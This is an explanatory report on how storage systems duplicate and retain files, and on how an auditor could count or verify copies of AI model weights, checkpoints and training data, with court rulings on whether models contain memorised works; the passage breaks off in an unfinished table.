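# Verifying how many copies of model weights and training data exist in storage

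## How storage systems keep, share and preserve files

A trained AI model is a set of files. Most of their bytes are the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, and anyone with a full set of weights and enough computing power can run the model. Verifying how many copies of the weights or training data exist means showing someone who did not make the copies that no more than a stated number exist anywhere. That number may be zero, as when a court orders a company to destroy a dataset and someone wants to check the company's report that it has done so.

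Whether anyone can check how many copies of a file exist depends first on how storage works. Large storage systems cut files into pieces, store identical pieces only once, keep old versions and send duplicates to other buildings, mostly without any action by the person who saved the file. Copying a file therefore may not store its data a second time, and deleting it may leave old versions or duplicates behind. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2026), in *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, warn that the software layers between files and disks have made storage harder to manage and configuration errors more likely.

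### Blocks, pointers and hashes

A disk holds blocks. A block is a run of bytes, often a few kilobytes long, at a numbered position. The file system, which is the software that presents folders and file names, keeps a list of pointers for each file, and each pointer gives the position of one block. Opening a file means following its pointers in order. Deleting one, in the ordinary sense, removes the name and releases the blocks for reuse, but the bytes stay on the disk until new data overwrites them. (Making them unrecoverable is a separate job, sanitisation.)

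A pointer can also refer to a whole file on another machine. On Hugging Face, a public hub where many developers publish models, the page *K2 / model-00003-of-00027.safetensors* shows a 135-byte text pointer that stands in for a 4.86 GB file on a remote server. The page also gives the file's hash.

A hash, or fingerprint, is a short number of fixed length that an algorithm computes from a piece of data. The same bytes always give the same hash, and changing a single byte gives a completely different one. A storage system can therefore establish that two blocks are identical by comparing their hashes, without reading the older block back from disk. Two different blocks could in principle share a hash. Zhu, Li and Patterson estimate in *Avoiding the Disk Bottleneck in the Data Domain Deduplication File System* that this is many orders of magnitude less likely than a hardware error, at least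 for the 160-bit hash in their commercial backup system. Comparing hashes only tests for exact equality. If someone slightly rounds every number in a weights file, the new hash has no visible relation to the old one.

### Writing a file to a deduplicating system

Deduplication stores each identical block once and points every file that contains it to that copy. This saves space because organisations often store the same data many times. *Benchmarking Content-Defined Chunking Algorithms for Data Deduplication* (Gregoriadis, Balduf and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the market research firm IDC that the world stores about nine times as much replicated data as unique data. It also cites studies at Microsoft and EMC that found space savings of up to 83%.

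In Data Domain, the system that Zhu and colleagues describe, a write goes like this:

1. The system cuts the incoming stream of bytes into blocks, which average 8 KB.
2. It computes a hash of each block.
3. It looks for that hash among the hashes of the blocks already in store.
4. If the hash is there, the system writes no new data and only records another pointer. If it is missing, the system packs the block together with other new blocks, compresses them, appends them to the disk in a container of several megabytes, and adds the hash to its index.
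5. It saves the file itself as an ordered list of references to blocks. *Information Leakage in Encrypted Deduplication via Frequency Analysis* (2019) calls this list a file recipe.

If someone saves the 4.86 GB weights file to such a system twice, under two names, the first save writes roughly 590,000 blocks. The second writes only a recipe, which takes about 12 MB at 20 bytes per hash. Both names open a complete file. A deduplicated file may still be stored more than once. Zhu and colleagues write only that their system "does its best" to keep one copy of each block, and a second system in another building has its own index and its own blocks. Many systems do not deduplicate at all, because the index needs a lot of memory. Debian's *zfsconcepts*, a manual page for the widely used file system ZFS, recommends at least 1.25 GiB of memory for every TiB of storage before turning deduplication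 on.

The number of duplicates the system finds depends on where it divides files into blocks. Fixed-size blocks are simple and fast, but they fail badly when someone inserts a byte near the start of a file. Every later boundary then falls one byte off, so every later block has different content and a different hash, even though nearly all of the file is unchanged. Gregoriadis and colleagues call this the boundary-shift problem.

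Content-defined cutting prevents an insertion from shifting every later block boundary relative to the content. In the oldest version, the program slides a small window (32 bytes wide in the tests by Gregoriadis and colleagues) along the file one byte at a time, computes a hash of the window's contents, and cuts wherever *b* chosen bits of that hash match a fixed pattern. On random data, the chance of a cut at any byte is 2<sup>−b</sup>, so blocks average about 2<sup>b</sup> bytes, or roughly 8 KB when *b* = 13. Since each cut depends only on nearby bytes, an insertion changes the block or two around it, and later boundaries fall at the same points in the content as before.

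Weights files change differently. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a narrower task, changes numbers throughout the file without inserting any. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a continuous drift away from the original model. Blocks containing changed numbers no longer match the original, wherever the program cuts the file, but blocks from layers that fine-tuning left alone still match exactly. *ZipLLM* (2025) reports that most of the repeated blocks in model files are whole tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up a model's layers. Model hubs already exploit this repetition. According to the page for Hugging Face's *tiny-random-kimi-k2 / model.safetensors*, the company's storage layer, Xet, splits large files into unique chunks.

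### Copy-on-write, snapshots and clones

Many file systems change a file by overwriting its blocks in place. A copy-on-write system such as ZFS writes the changed block to a new place and then moves the pointer, leaving the old block where it was. The original purpose was safety, because a crash halfway through a write leaves the old version intact. The design also matters for counting copies, because a system that keeps the old pointers also keeps the old version of the file.

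A snapshot is a read-only record of a file system at one moment. Suppose a file consists of blocks A, B and C when an administrator takes a snapshot. A user then edits the middle of the file, and the system writes a new block, B′. The live file now consists of A, B′ and C, while the snapshot still consists of A, B and C. The disk now holds two complete versions of the file in four blocks. If the user then deletes the file, the system can free B′, since nothing else points to it, but it cannot free A, B or C because the snapshot still points to them. Oracle's *Overview of ZFS Snapshots* explains that a snapshot continues to reference old data and so keeps that space from becoming free.

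Snapshots take almost no time to make and at first use no extra space, so administrators commonly schedule them hourly or daily. Oracle gives the theoretical maximum number of snapshots as 2<sup>64</sup>.

A clone is a writable file system that starts out with the contents of a snapshot and shares its blocks. Creating one takes as little time and space as creating a snapshot. ZFS does not allow the snapshot to be destroyed while the clone exists. Newer versions of ZFS can also clone single files, and according to the Debian manual page, many common copying programs now try this automatically. Cloning works only under certain conditions. For instance, the blocks must not be encrypted, and on most versions of Linux the clone must stay in the same dataset. The same copy command may therefore produce a second set of blocks or a file that shares the original's blocks, and the user sees no difference.

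Because files and snapshots share blocks, a system needs a way to tell when a block is free. Some systems keep a reference count, the number of pointers to each block, and free the block when the count reaches zero. Others run garbage collection, in which a program periodically goes through all the recipes and snapshots, finds which blocks still have a pointer, and reclaims the rest. Botelho, Shilane and colleagues (2013), in *Memory Efficient Sanitization of a Deduplicated Storage System*, note that in large systems the standard ways of tracking references need more memory than is available. Until the collector has run, blocks that belong to no file remain on the disk.

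### Copies that operators make on purpose

Sharing saves space, but one bad disk can damage every file that points to data on it, so operators add redundancy back. Replication keeps a complete second or third set of the data on other disks, often in another city, and updates it as the original changes.

Erasure coding gives similar protection to replication but uses less space. The system cuts a file into fragments and computes extra ones, so that any large enough subset can rebuild the file. For example, a system that cuts a file into ten fragments, computes four more, and stores each on a separate disk can lose any four disks and still recover the file. The fragments take up 1.4 times the file's size, while three full replicas take up three times. No single disk holds the whole file, but a thief could rebuild it from any ten disks.

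Backups protect against users and software destroying good data, since replication would copy the damage. The storage industry association SNIA defines a backup in its *Online Dictionary* as a collection of data kept for recovery in case the original is lost or inaccessible. A full backup copies everything, while an incremental backup copies only what has changed since a previous one, so a restore usually needs the last full backup and the increments that followed it. Zhu and colleagues describe the usual routine in data centres as one full backup a week with increments on the days between, and they use a retention period of 15 weeks. A file that stays unchanged for those 15 weeks appears in 15 full backups, or 30 if the data centre also sends copies offsite in case of disaster, as many do. If both sites use deduplication, those 30 entries might refer to only two stored sets of blocks, one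 at each site.

Cloud storage keeps files as objects, which users retrieve by key, and can also keep old versions of them. With object versioning on, a new upload under an existing key leaves the earlier object in place as a previous version, and an ordinary delete request adds a marker that hides the object but does not remove the data. A retention lock prevents anyone from altering or deleting an object before a set date, and in its strictest form even the account's owner cannot lift it. Companies use these locks to satisfy record-keeping rules and to protect backups from ransomware. Some storage must also eliminate data once a mandatory retention period ends. *Secure Deletion for a Versioning File System* (Peterson and Burns, 2005) presents a design for such storage.

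### Weights, checkpoints and datasets as files

In the common formats, safetensors and GGUF, a weights file starts with a header that lists each tensor's name, shape, data type and position, followed by the tensors themselves, as *ZipLLM* explains. The file's size is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. *TierCheck* (2026) counts two bytes per parameter for weights in the usual 16-bit format. Developers can reduce this by quantising the model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters and is among the largest models with public weights. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here* puts its official repository, in a 4-bit format, at roughly 1.56 TB, so a 20 TB hard disk would hold a dozen copies.

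A checkpoint, the saved state from which a training run can resume, is bigger than the weights alone because it also contains the values stored by the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) describe a checkpoint that consists almost entirely of three arrays of equal size: the weights at full 32-bit precision, a running average of each weight's gradient (the direction in which training pushes it), and a running average of the gradient's square. Each array takes four bytes per parameter, for a total of twelve. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts the same three arrays. *TierCheck* counts fourteen bytes per parameter, and the difference equals the size of a 16-bit working copy of the weights, which Olmo-core leaves out of the checkpoint and rebuilds on loading.

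| Files | Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 70 billion | 2 | 140 GB | arithmetic |
| Checkpoint | 70 billion | 12 | about 840 GB | *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* |
| Checkpoint | 166.7 billion | 12 | 1,863 GiB (2.0 TB) | Tao and colleagues |
| 4-bit weights, Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | about 0.56 | about 1.56 TB | iGeeksBlog |

Files this large are usually split into shards, separate files that each hold part of the whole. The K2 file above is shard 3 of 27. During training, the split depends on the hardware. *LLMTailor* (2026) describes a common setup in which each GPU writes its own share of the optimizer's state, while the weights go into one consolidated file. In Olmo-core, every process writes its own pieces. Tao and colleagues point out that rearranging the processors changes the files but hardly affects their total size.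 Two saves of the same training state can therefore consist of different files with different hashes.

Training runs save checkpoints often because machines fail often. *BitSnap* (2025) cites two crashes a day for Meta's OPT and eight a day for Llama 3.1. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on the trillion-parameter model Ling-1T, works out how often to save. Let each save cost *C* minutes, let the run fail *F* times a day, and let *s* be the minutes between saves. There are 1440 minutes in a day, so saving costs 1440·*C*/*s* minutes a day. Each failure loses on average half an interval of work, which comes to *F*·*s*/2. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal:

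*s* = √(2880·*C*/*F*)

With two failures a day and a save that takes 1.6 minutes, the checkpoint interval would be 48 minutes, which is what the Ling-1T team used. That is 30 checkpoints a day. At twelve bytes per parameter, they would come to about 360 TB daily if nobody deleted any. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports a store of roughly 2,252 TB for a 504-GPU cluster, which these checkpoints would fill in under a week. Teams therefore have good reason to delete checkpoints, but their policies vary. Lan and colleagues cite reports that some production pipelines keep every checkpoint for traceability.

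After training, engineers make more copies of the weights when they convert them to other formats, quantise them or fine-tune them. To serve a model, an operator loads a full set of weights, usually from a nearby disk, into the memory of each group of processors that answers requests, and a popular model runs on many such groups in several regions. Lan and colleagues report that storage for models and datasets on Hugging Face grew from 0.28 petabytes in 2023 to over 76 petabytes at the end of 2025, and that fine-tuned variants made up 99.1% of the model storage.

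Each stage of preparing a training dataset writes a new set of files. A developer collects raw text, filters it, removes duplicates and converts it to tokens, the numbered word fragments that a model reads. A team that may want to repeat a later stage has to keep the files from earlier stages. At four bytes per token, ten trillion tokens take 40 TB. The checkpoint does not contain the dataset. In Olmo-core, it holds a manifest of the data and the position the run had reached.

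### Who wants a count

A developer's security team wants a list of the copies of the weights more than a count, because any copy could be stolen and the team can only guard the copies it has found. The team has administrator access to the company's own systems, so the hard part is finding copies in places like old snapshots, forgotten test servers and engineers' past exports.

Regulators and courts mostly want no copies to remain. A data protection authority may order a company to delete personal data, or a model trained on it, and then has to decide whether to accept a written assurance that the company has done so. A court may order a company to preserve files as evidence during a lawsuit and to destroy them after judgment. In either case, someone has to decide whether the order covers a backup that will expire in 15 weeks anyway.

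Parties checking each other's compliance with an agreement have the least access. A cloud provider that hosts another company's model under licence may promise to run it only on certain machines, and rival states might one day promise each other to keep a dangerous model at a fixed number of sites. The other side must then establish that no other copy exists in places it cannot enter, relying on statements from a party that may have strong reasons to keep one.

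## What counts as a copy of weights or of training data

A promise to keep at most five copies of a model means little until both sides agree on what counts as a copy. They could count names, meaning every path, object key, snapshot entry and backup entry through which someone can read the file. They could count physical copies, each a separate set of stored blocks from which a computer can rebuild the whole file. Or they could count the copies that a particular person could recover with the passwords, keys and equipment that person has. These counts can differ widely for the same file.

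### One file with 198 names

Take a model with one trillion parameters, saved at two bytes each. Its weights fill 2 TB, and for simplicity they sit in a single file. The company that trained the model stores the file like this:

- The file has three names in a deduplicating storage pool, because the training team, the serving team and the archive each saved it in their own folder.
- The pool takes a snapshot every day and keeps the last 30.
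- A second site mirrors the whole pool, snapshots included.
- Every week a full backup goes to tape without deduplication, and the company keeps the last four.

Once the file has been there for a month, every snapshot and every tape backup contains all three names.

| Place | Names | Physical copies | Space taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pool | 3 + (30 × 3) = 93 | 1 | 2 TB |
| Mirror | 93 | 1 | 2 TB |
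| Tapes | 4 × 3 = 12 | 12 | 24 TB |
| Total | 198 | 14 | 28 TB |

Anyone who added up the file sizes listed under the 198 names would arrive at 396 TB.

Now the company deletes the file from the three folders, and the mirror repeats the deletion. This removes six names and leaves 192. The number of physical copies stays at 14, because the snapshots at both sites still point to the blocks and the tapes are unchanged. The company could truthfully report that it had deleted the model from every folder at both sites while still having all 14 copies.

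A file can also lose all its names while physical copies remain. If the company keeps overwriting its oldest tape backup each week, the number of copies on tape falls from 12 to 9, 6, 3 and then none, and after 30 days the last snapshot containing the file expires as well. The file then has no names, but its blocks stay on the disks at both sites until the system reclaims and overwrites them, so a specialist with the disks might still rebuild two copies. A list of names therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of physical copies, and is mainly useful for showing where to look.

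The number of recoverable copies depends on who is trying to recover them. Right after the deletion, an engineer who can open only the live folders can recover none, while an administrator with access to the snapshots, the mirror and the tapes can recover all 14. If the company had encrypted the tapes and then lost the key, the administrator could recover only two. Anyone who claims that a file is unrecoverable should specify by whom. For an upper-limit claim, the physical count is safer because it does not depend on guesses about what a thief can do.

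### Fragments, keys and memory

Erasure coding complicates even the physical count. Suppose the company uses the earlier scheme of ten fragments plus four extra ones, any ten of which can rebuild the file, and spreads them over four buildings that hold four, four, three and three. Any three buildings hold enough fragments to rebuild the file, but no two do. An inspector who checked each building separately would find no copy, although the company has one. The sensible rule is to count across all the places whose fragments someone could bring together. If any *k* of *n* fragments are enough, the number of separate physical copies is *n*/*k* rounded down, which here is one.

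Closing a single building does not change that number. To bring it to zero, the company has to destroy at least five fragments, leaving no more than nine. Even when the count is zero, up to nine-tenths of the weights may survive in readable form if the original ten fragments are plain slices of the file.

If the key to an encrypted file is gone, all the file's bytes are still there but nobody can read them. It seems best to include such a file in the physical count and leave it out of the recoverable count. If somebody later finds the key in an old backup, only the recoverable count has to change. Establishing that no copy of the key survives is hard, because a typical key is 32 bytes long and fits on a slip of paper. The company now has to count copies of that key instead of copies of a 2 TB file.

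The company might also split the key among five directors so that it takes any three of them to reconstruct it. There is still only one physical copy, even though ten different groups of three could recover it. The arrangement limits access only until three directors first use it, because the whole key is then in some computer's memory, where whoever controls the computer can save it.

Weights in use are another case, which a storage inventory will normally miss. While an operator serves a model, its weights stay unchanged in the memory of the processors (GPUs) that run it. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that the weights are unencrypted there, even with confidential computing, a hardware mode that restricts which programs may read the memory. Serving software also stores the weights in large unbroken regions, so a thief with a raw dump of the memory can work out where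 each layer begins and what its parameters are.

That is a complete copy by any reasonable standard. If the company serves its model on 50 groups of processors, it has 50 additional physical copies, for a total of 64. Those 50 disappear when the power goes off, so a count that includes them should state its date and time. Jain and colleagues propose shuffling the layout of the weights so that a raw dump can't be interpreted without a map of the layout. They describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy", which is a good reason to keep counting shuffled copies as recoverable.

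Finally, a company may have to delete model A while lawfully keeping model B, which it made by fine-tuning some of A's layers. In a deduplicating pool, the two models share the blocks that store the unchanged layers, so those blocks remain when the company deletes A. They are part of A but not a physical copy of it. If an order covers any part of A, however, the company must delete B too.

Deleting A is even harder if the pool stores B as a list of differences from A. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) built a system that does this for fine-tuned models, which they describe in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, a version of the *ZipLLM* paper. Whenever someone opens B, the system fetches A's tensors and applies the differences, so it has to keep all or nearly all of A for as long as B exists, whether or not A still has a name. Before it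 could release A's blocks, the company would have to rebuild B in full and save it as a standalone file.

### Altered copies

The copies described so far have the same bytes as the original, at least after decoding. A developer can also change the bytes and still have a model that does the same work, and exact hashes can't identify such a copy. Commercial tracking tools share this limit. Palo Alto Networks' *Manage AI Model Versions Using Content-Based Fingerprinting*, a manual page for a security product, describes a registry that computes a fingerprint from a model's contents to recognise the same model on Amazon's storage, Google's storage or Hugging Face. The registry records a modified model as a new version, and it registers even an unmodified model as a separate one if someone scans it under another display name.

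Much depends on what the developer did to the file, and on whether the person searching hashes whole files or individual tensors.

| Change | Does the file hash match? | Do tensor hashes match? | Can someone get the original back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-sharding, or putting tensors in another order | No | Yes, unless the split cuts through tensors | Exactly |
| Converting 16-bit numbers to 32-bit | No | No | Exactly |
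| Quantising | No | Not for quantised tensors | Approximately |
| Fine-tuning | No | Only for untouched tensors | Approximately |
| Merging with another model | No | Mostly not | Approximately, with the other model |
| Storing as a difference from a base model | No | No | Exactly, with the base model |

Trivial changes to a copy stop its file hash from matching the original's. Wang and colleagues note that many files list their tensors alphabetically rather than in the base model's order. Converting bfloat16, the most common 16-bit format for weights, to 32 bits adds sixteen zero bits to each number. A 2 TB file then becomes a 4 TB file that contains exactly the same model but no longer matches any hash of the original.

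Merging means averaging the weights of two parent models, *a* and *b*. Someone who has the merged weights *w* = (*a* + *b*)/2 and the parent *a* can compute *b* = 2*w* − *a*, apart from rounding errors. When one parent is public, the merged file is therefore close to a copy of the other.

Differences from a base model need particular care because they can be very small. Wang and colleagues sampled 1,742 repositories from Hugging Face and found that 388 held only adapters, which are small sets of extra weights for use with an existing base model. They averaged about 52 MB. An adapter is useless alone, but anyone who has it and can download the base model has the complete fine-tuned model. A search for large files would miss the adapter. Wang and colleagues also suggest that a hub could keep only the base model and produce quantised versions on request. A quantised version would then have a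 name but no stored blocks of its own.

In the same study, Wang and colleagues hashed 5.69 million files, totaling 11.89 petabytes, across the public model repositories on Hugging Face. About 1.18 million were exact duplicates, often because users had uploaded a popular model again without changing it. These duplicates made up one file in five but only 8.2% of the bytes. The team then compared four sizes of unit on their sample of 1,742 repositories, which totaled 20.16 TB.

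| Unit compared | Distinct units | Bytes removed as duplicates | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 5,683 | 3.8% | 6,503 MB/s |
| Layer | 63,878 | 7.5% | 1,290 MB/s |
| Tensor | 452,109 | 11.1% | 1,350 MB/s |
| Block of about 85 KB | 221,818,920 | 12.1% | 52 MB/s |

Hashing blocks finds slightly more duplicate data than hashing whole tensors, mainly because some developers add words to a model's vocabulary. This enlarges the table of word vectors and so changes the hash of the whole tensor, but most blocks inside it stay the same. The gain is small given that an index of blocks has almost 500 times as many entries as an index of tensors.

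All 1,742 repositories belonged to five model families, such as Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Although most of the files had close relatives in the sample, exact matching identified at most an eighth of the bytes as repeats. When Wang and colleagues also stored fine-tuned models as differences from their base and compressed the result, they reduced storage by 49.5%. Some of that reduction came from ordinary compression, since removing duplicate files and compressing each model separately already saved 34.6%. Savings also vary a lot between repositories. Wang and colleagues cite Hugging Face's own finding that its block-level system reduced one public repository of quantised Gemma 2 files from 191 GB to 97 GB.

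Exact matching misses altered copies of datasets just as easily. A tokenised dataset has different bytes from the original, although anyone with the same tokeniser can recover the text. Shuffling changes only the order of the documents, but if documents average 3 KB and blocks average 8 KB, most blocks contain pieces of several neighbouring documents, so hardly any block recurs after a shuffle. Hashing each document separately avoids this problem because the order no longer matters. If the data is tokenised, the searcher has to decode the tokens first.

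Filtering is a harder case, because no technique can determine how much of a dataset must remain for it to count as a copy. A rival developer would probably be satisfied with a version that contains 90% of the documents. But if a company must delete a patient's medical record, even a version with 1% of the documents that includes the record counts as a copy. An order or agreement about a dataset should therefore specify whether it protects the collection or the individual records.

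### Testing whether one model comes from another

Someone who suspects that a file is an altered copy can measure how similar it is to the original. Wang and colleagues use a quantity they call bit distance. They line up two models whose tensors have the same shapes, compare them number by number, and take the average count of differing bits:

*D* = (1/*n*) Σ *H*(*w*<sub>i</sub>, *ŵ*<sub>i</sub>)

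Here *n* is the number of weights, *w*<sub>i</sub> and *ŵ*<sub>i</sub> are the weights at position *i* in the two models, and *H* counts the bits in which they differ. For 16-bit weights, *D* lies between 0 and 16. Fine-tuning mostly changes the last digits of each weight and almost never its sign, so related models have a small *D*. Among 311 models from four families, linking every pair with a small *D* produced clusters that largely matched the families.

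It is hard to choose a distance threshold for deciding whether one model was fine-tuned from another. Wang and colleagues estimated from simulations that a fine-tuned model would be 3.5 to 6 from its base, and that unrelated models would be more than 6 apart. But Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which they treat as separate though closely related base models, are only about 4 apart. They set the threshold at 4, which classified 93.5% of pairs correctly but can misclassify a heavily fine-tuned model as unrelated to its base.

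An accuracy of 93.5% is good enough for tidying up a model hub, where a mistake wastes some disk space, but it is a poor basis for an accusation. If the error rate is the same for related and unrelated models, a search through 10,000 unrelated models of matching shape would produce about 650 false alarms. A developer can easily evade the test by reordering the neurons inside a layer, along with their connections. This does not change what the model computes, but a comparison by position then finds little in common. The test also cannot compare a quantised file directly with a 16-bit original, because the bits no longer line up.

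Other tests check whether the suspect is closer to the supposed parent than chance would explain. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) uses unrelated models as a baseline for expected similarity, since a model is usually closer to its true parent than to unrelated models. One proposed use is finding which of an organisation's models inherited a security flaw from a base model. The method is meant for lighter customisation, such as fine-tuning.

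*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier methods for offering no provable limit on their errors. Its own method tests a list of candidate models in sequence and excludes candidates until it has a small set that should contain all the true relatives with a chosen level of confidence. With 50 candidates, two true relatives and a permitted error rate of 5%, the set contained both relatives in 96% of trials and had 2.1 members on average, so it rarely included an unrelated model.

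That is a real improvement on a bare threshold, but the guarantee covers only models on the list. None of these methods can discover a file that nobody has given to the tester. They can help an investigator trace the origin of a suspicious model, but they cannot establish an upper limit on how many others exist. They also show only that one model descends from another, not that it is a copy. A fine-tuned model may have lost the abilities that made the original worth controlling or kept all of them, so the parties have to specify in their agreement which descendants count.

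### Is a trained model a copy of its training data?

A model almost certainly cannot contain its whole training dataset word for word. The 2 TB weights file holds 16 trillion bits. If the company trained the model on ten trillion tokens, the file has 1.6 bits per token, which is too little for ordinary text even under strong compression. But the file has plenty of room for individual works, since the lyrics of nine songs take up perhaps 20 kilobytes.

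On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich I decided GEMA v OpenAI, a case about the lyrics of nine songs. GEMA, the German collecting society for music rights, argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that the chatbot reproduced large parts of them verbatim in answer to simple queries, according to a law firm's summary, Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains that the court considered separately whether OpenAI could store the lyrics in the model's parameters and whether the chatbot could reproduce them in its answers, and found both unlawful. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the judges considered the lyrics "reproducibly contained" in model versions 4 and 4o, and ordered OpenAI to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

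A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled the other way in Getty Images v Stability AI, a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped a key part of its claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025, in Press Gazette). The remaining question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. According to Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty’s UK showdown with Stability AI*, the judge accepted that an intangible model could be an "article" under the statute. But she found that the weights had never stored the visual information of Getty's pictures and had only learned patterns and features from them. She also rejected Getty's argument that it was enough for the copying to coincide with the making of the model (quoted in Mondaq).

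The rulings contradict each other less than their outcomes might suggest, because they applied different law to different kinds of model. The Munich judges based their reasoning on particular lyrics that the model reproduced almost word for word, while the London judge found that the model in that case stored no such works. Neither court treated a model as a copy of an entire dataset, and the European Audiovisual Observatory points out that the Munich decision relates only to the nine lyrics at issue. The useful question is therefore which works a given model contains, and answering it requires testing for each work.

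On 31 July 2026, the same Munich chamber explained its test in GEMA v Suno, a case about a music generator. DATEV, a German service company for tax and legal professionals, published the court's statement. GEMA took six well-known songs that Suno had used in training, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". For each song, it entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, but no instructions about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. The court found the original elements of the music recognisable in the results and ruled out coincidence because the songs were too long and complex. It concluded that versions 3.5 and 4 of the model contained all six songs.

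Suno objected that its weights held only generalised patterns, and that the prompts themselves had pushed the output towards the originals. GEMA's claim concerned the music and the prompts contained only words, which partly answers this objection. According to dpa-AFX's *Münchner Gericht schützt Musiker gegen KI-Nutzung*, presiding judge Elke Schwager found it impossible that songs could go into training and come out recognisable while copyright disappeared in between. Her reasoning is more a legal argument than a measurement. Six famous songs selected by the claimant can establish that a model contains some works, but not how many others it contains.

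With text, the result of such a test also depends on the number of attempts, because a chatbot normally draws each token at random from a range of likely ones. If the model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 99%, the whole passage appears in 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61%, of attempts. At 90% per token, it appears about once in 194 attempts, and at 50% practically never. A court has to decide how low the probability can be before the model no longer counts as containing the passage. Showing that a model contains no copies of a work is also much harder than showing that it contains one, because a test that finds nothing might have succeeded with a better prompt or another thousand attempts.

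Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the Munich approach stretches the meaning of "reproduction" far beyond what the law intended by including memorisation that is a side effect of training. OpenAI has appealed, and dpa-AFX's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* reported at the end of July 2026 that there was no final decision. The Suno judgment was not final either.

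The IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports that the judge in London herself gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the hearing in early November 2026, and Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still referred to the appeal as current on 23 November. According to Tobitt, Getty argues that something can be an infringing copy even if nobody made an actual copy. If the Court of Appeal agrees, Stability could be liable for a model that stores none of the pictures, and the finding about what the weights contain would stand.

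The Munich judges had expected guidance from the EU's Court of Justice in Like Company v Google, a Hungarian publisher's case about the Gemini chatbot, but they may not get it. On 3 November, the non-binding *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the Court to reject the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. Szpunar added that the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining generally covers training unless rights holders opt out, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*.

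If the Munich view survives, any count of a song's copies has to include models that memorised it. The company in the 2 TB example would have 14 physical copies of every lyric its model had memorised, plus one for each group of processors serving the model, and it would have to test every fine-tuned version separately. The location of each copy would matter too. The Munich order against OpenAI covers storage in Germany. In the English case, Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the weights entered the UK only in the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion, while the web version ran on servers abroad and would presumably not infringe even if Getty won.

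## Counting the copies inside a storage system

Once the parties agree on what counts as a copy, an auditor has to find the copies. This is easiest when the auditor has full administrator rights, a cooperative operator and the original 2 TB weights file for comparison. Even then, storage systems generally have no command that reports how many copies of a file exist, so the auditor has to work out the number from several incomplete records, and some of the figures that the systems display are misleading.

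### An audit in five steps

1. List every system and device that could hold the file, including cloud accounts, servers with their own disks, tape libraries and drives on shelves. Purchase records and cloud bills help, because the people who run the main pool may not know about a test cluster from two years ago.
2. On each system, walk through all the names: live files, snapshots, clones and old versions of objects.
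3. Compare the contents with the target file by hash, so that a copy under another name turns up as well.
4. Repeat the search on replicas and in backups, which have their own indexes and retention schedules.
5. Reconcile the copies found with the logs of who read or transferred the file. Every complete read should have led either to a copy on the list or to a use that left none.

A walk that starts from the visible folders can miss files, because ZFS lets an administrator keep a file system unmounted, and its files then appear in no folder until someone mounts it. The auditor should therefore get the list of file systems and snapshots from ZFS itself. According to Debian's *zfsprops* manual page, ZFS records a list of each snapshot's clones. It also gives each snapshot a 64-bit identifier that stays the same when someone sends the snapshot to another pool, so the auditor can match the snapshots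 at the main site with those on the mirror and find any that exist at only one of them. ZFS also records when someone last created or deleted a snapshot of a file system. If that time changes during the audit, the auditor has to walk that file system again.

For the third step, hashes that the system has already computed can save a lot of reading. In a deduplicating pool, the auditor can split the target file into blocks by the pool's own rule, hash 50 randomly chosen blocks, and look them up in the index. If the pool contains a complete copy, all 50 will be there. If none is there, the auditor can be 95% confident that the pool holds less than 6% of the file's blocks. ZFS's checksums for ordinary blocks are less helpful. The default algorithm is a quick test for damaged data and is too weak to serve as a fingerprint. Debian also notes that switching to another algorithm affects only data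 written afterwards, so identical blocks may have checksums from different algorithms. Without a usable index, the auditor has to read the stored data, which takes 22 hours for a 20 TB drive at 250 MB per second.

Reconciling the logs is simple in principle. Suppose in one month each of the 50 groups of processors serving the model loaded the weights four times, and each of four tape backups read the file three times, once under each of its names. That makes 212 complete reads, or 424 TB. If the logs show 426 TB, somebody read the file once more, and the auditor needs to know where the data went.

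Real logs have gaps. Snapshot mirroring copies blocks without opening the file, so the file log may not show the copy. ZFS records only when a file was last read, and administrators can turn that off to make the system faster. AWS's *S3 Storage Lens metrics glossary* describes the tracking of transfers between regions in S3, Amazon's cloud storage service, as "best-effort" and adds that some requests remain unclassified.

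### Space figures that mislead

Whether a forgotten 2 TB file shows up as 2 TB of used space depends on which disk-space figure the auditor reads, so checking disk space is not always a reliable shortcut.

Suppose a ZFS file system contains only the 2 TB file. An administrator takes a snapshot on Monday and another on Tuesday, and a user deletes the file on Wednesday. ZFS defines a snapshot's "used" space as the space that only that snapshot refers to. Both snapshots refer to the file, so neither snapshot's "used" figure includes the file's 2 TB.

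| ZFS figure after the deletion | Value |
|---|---|
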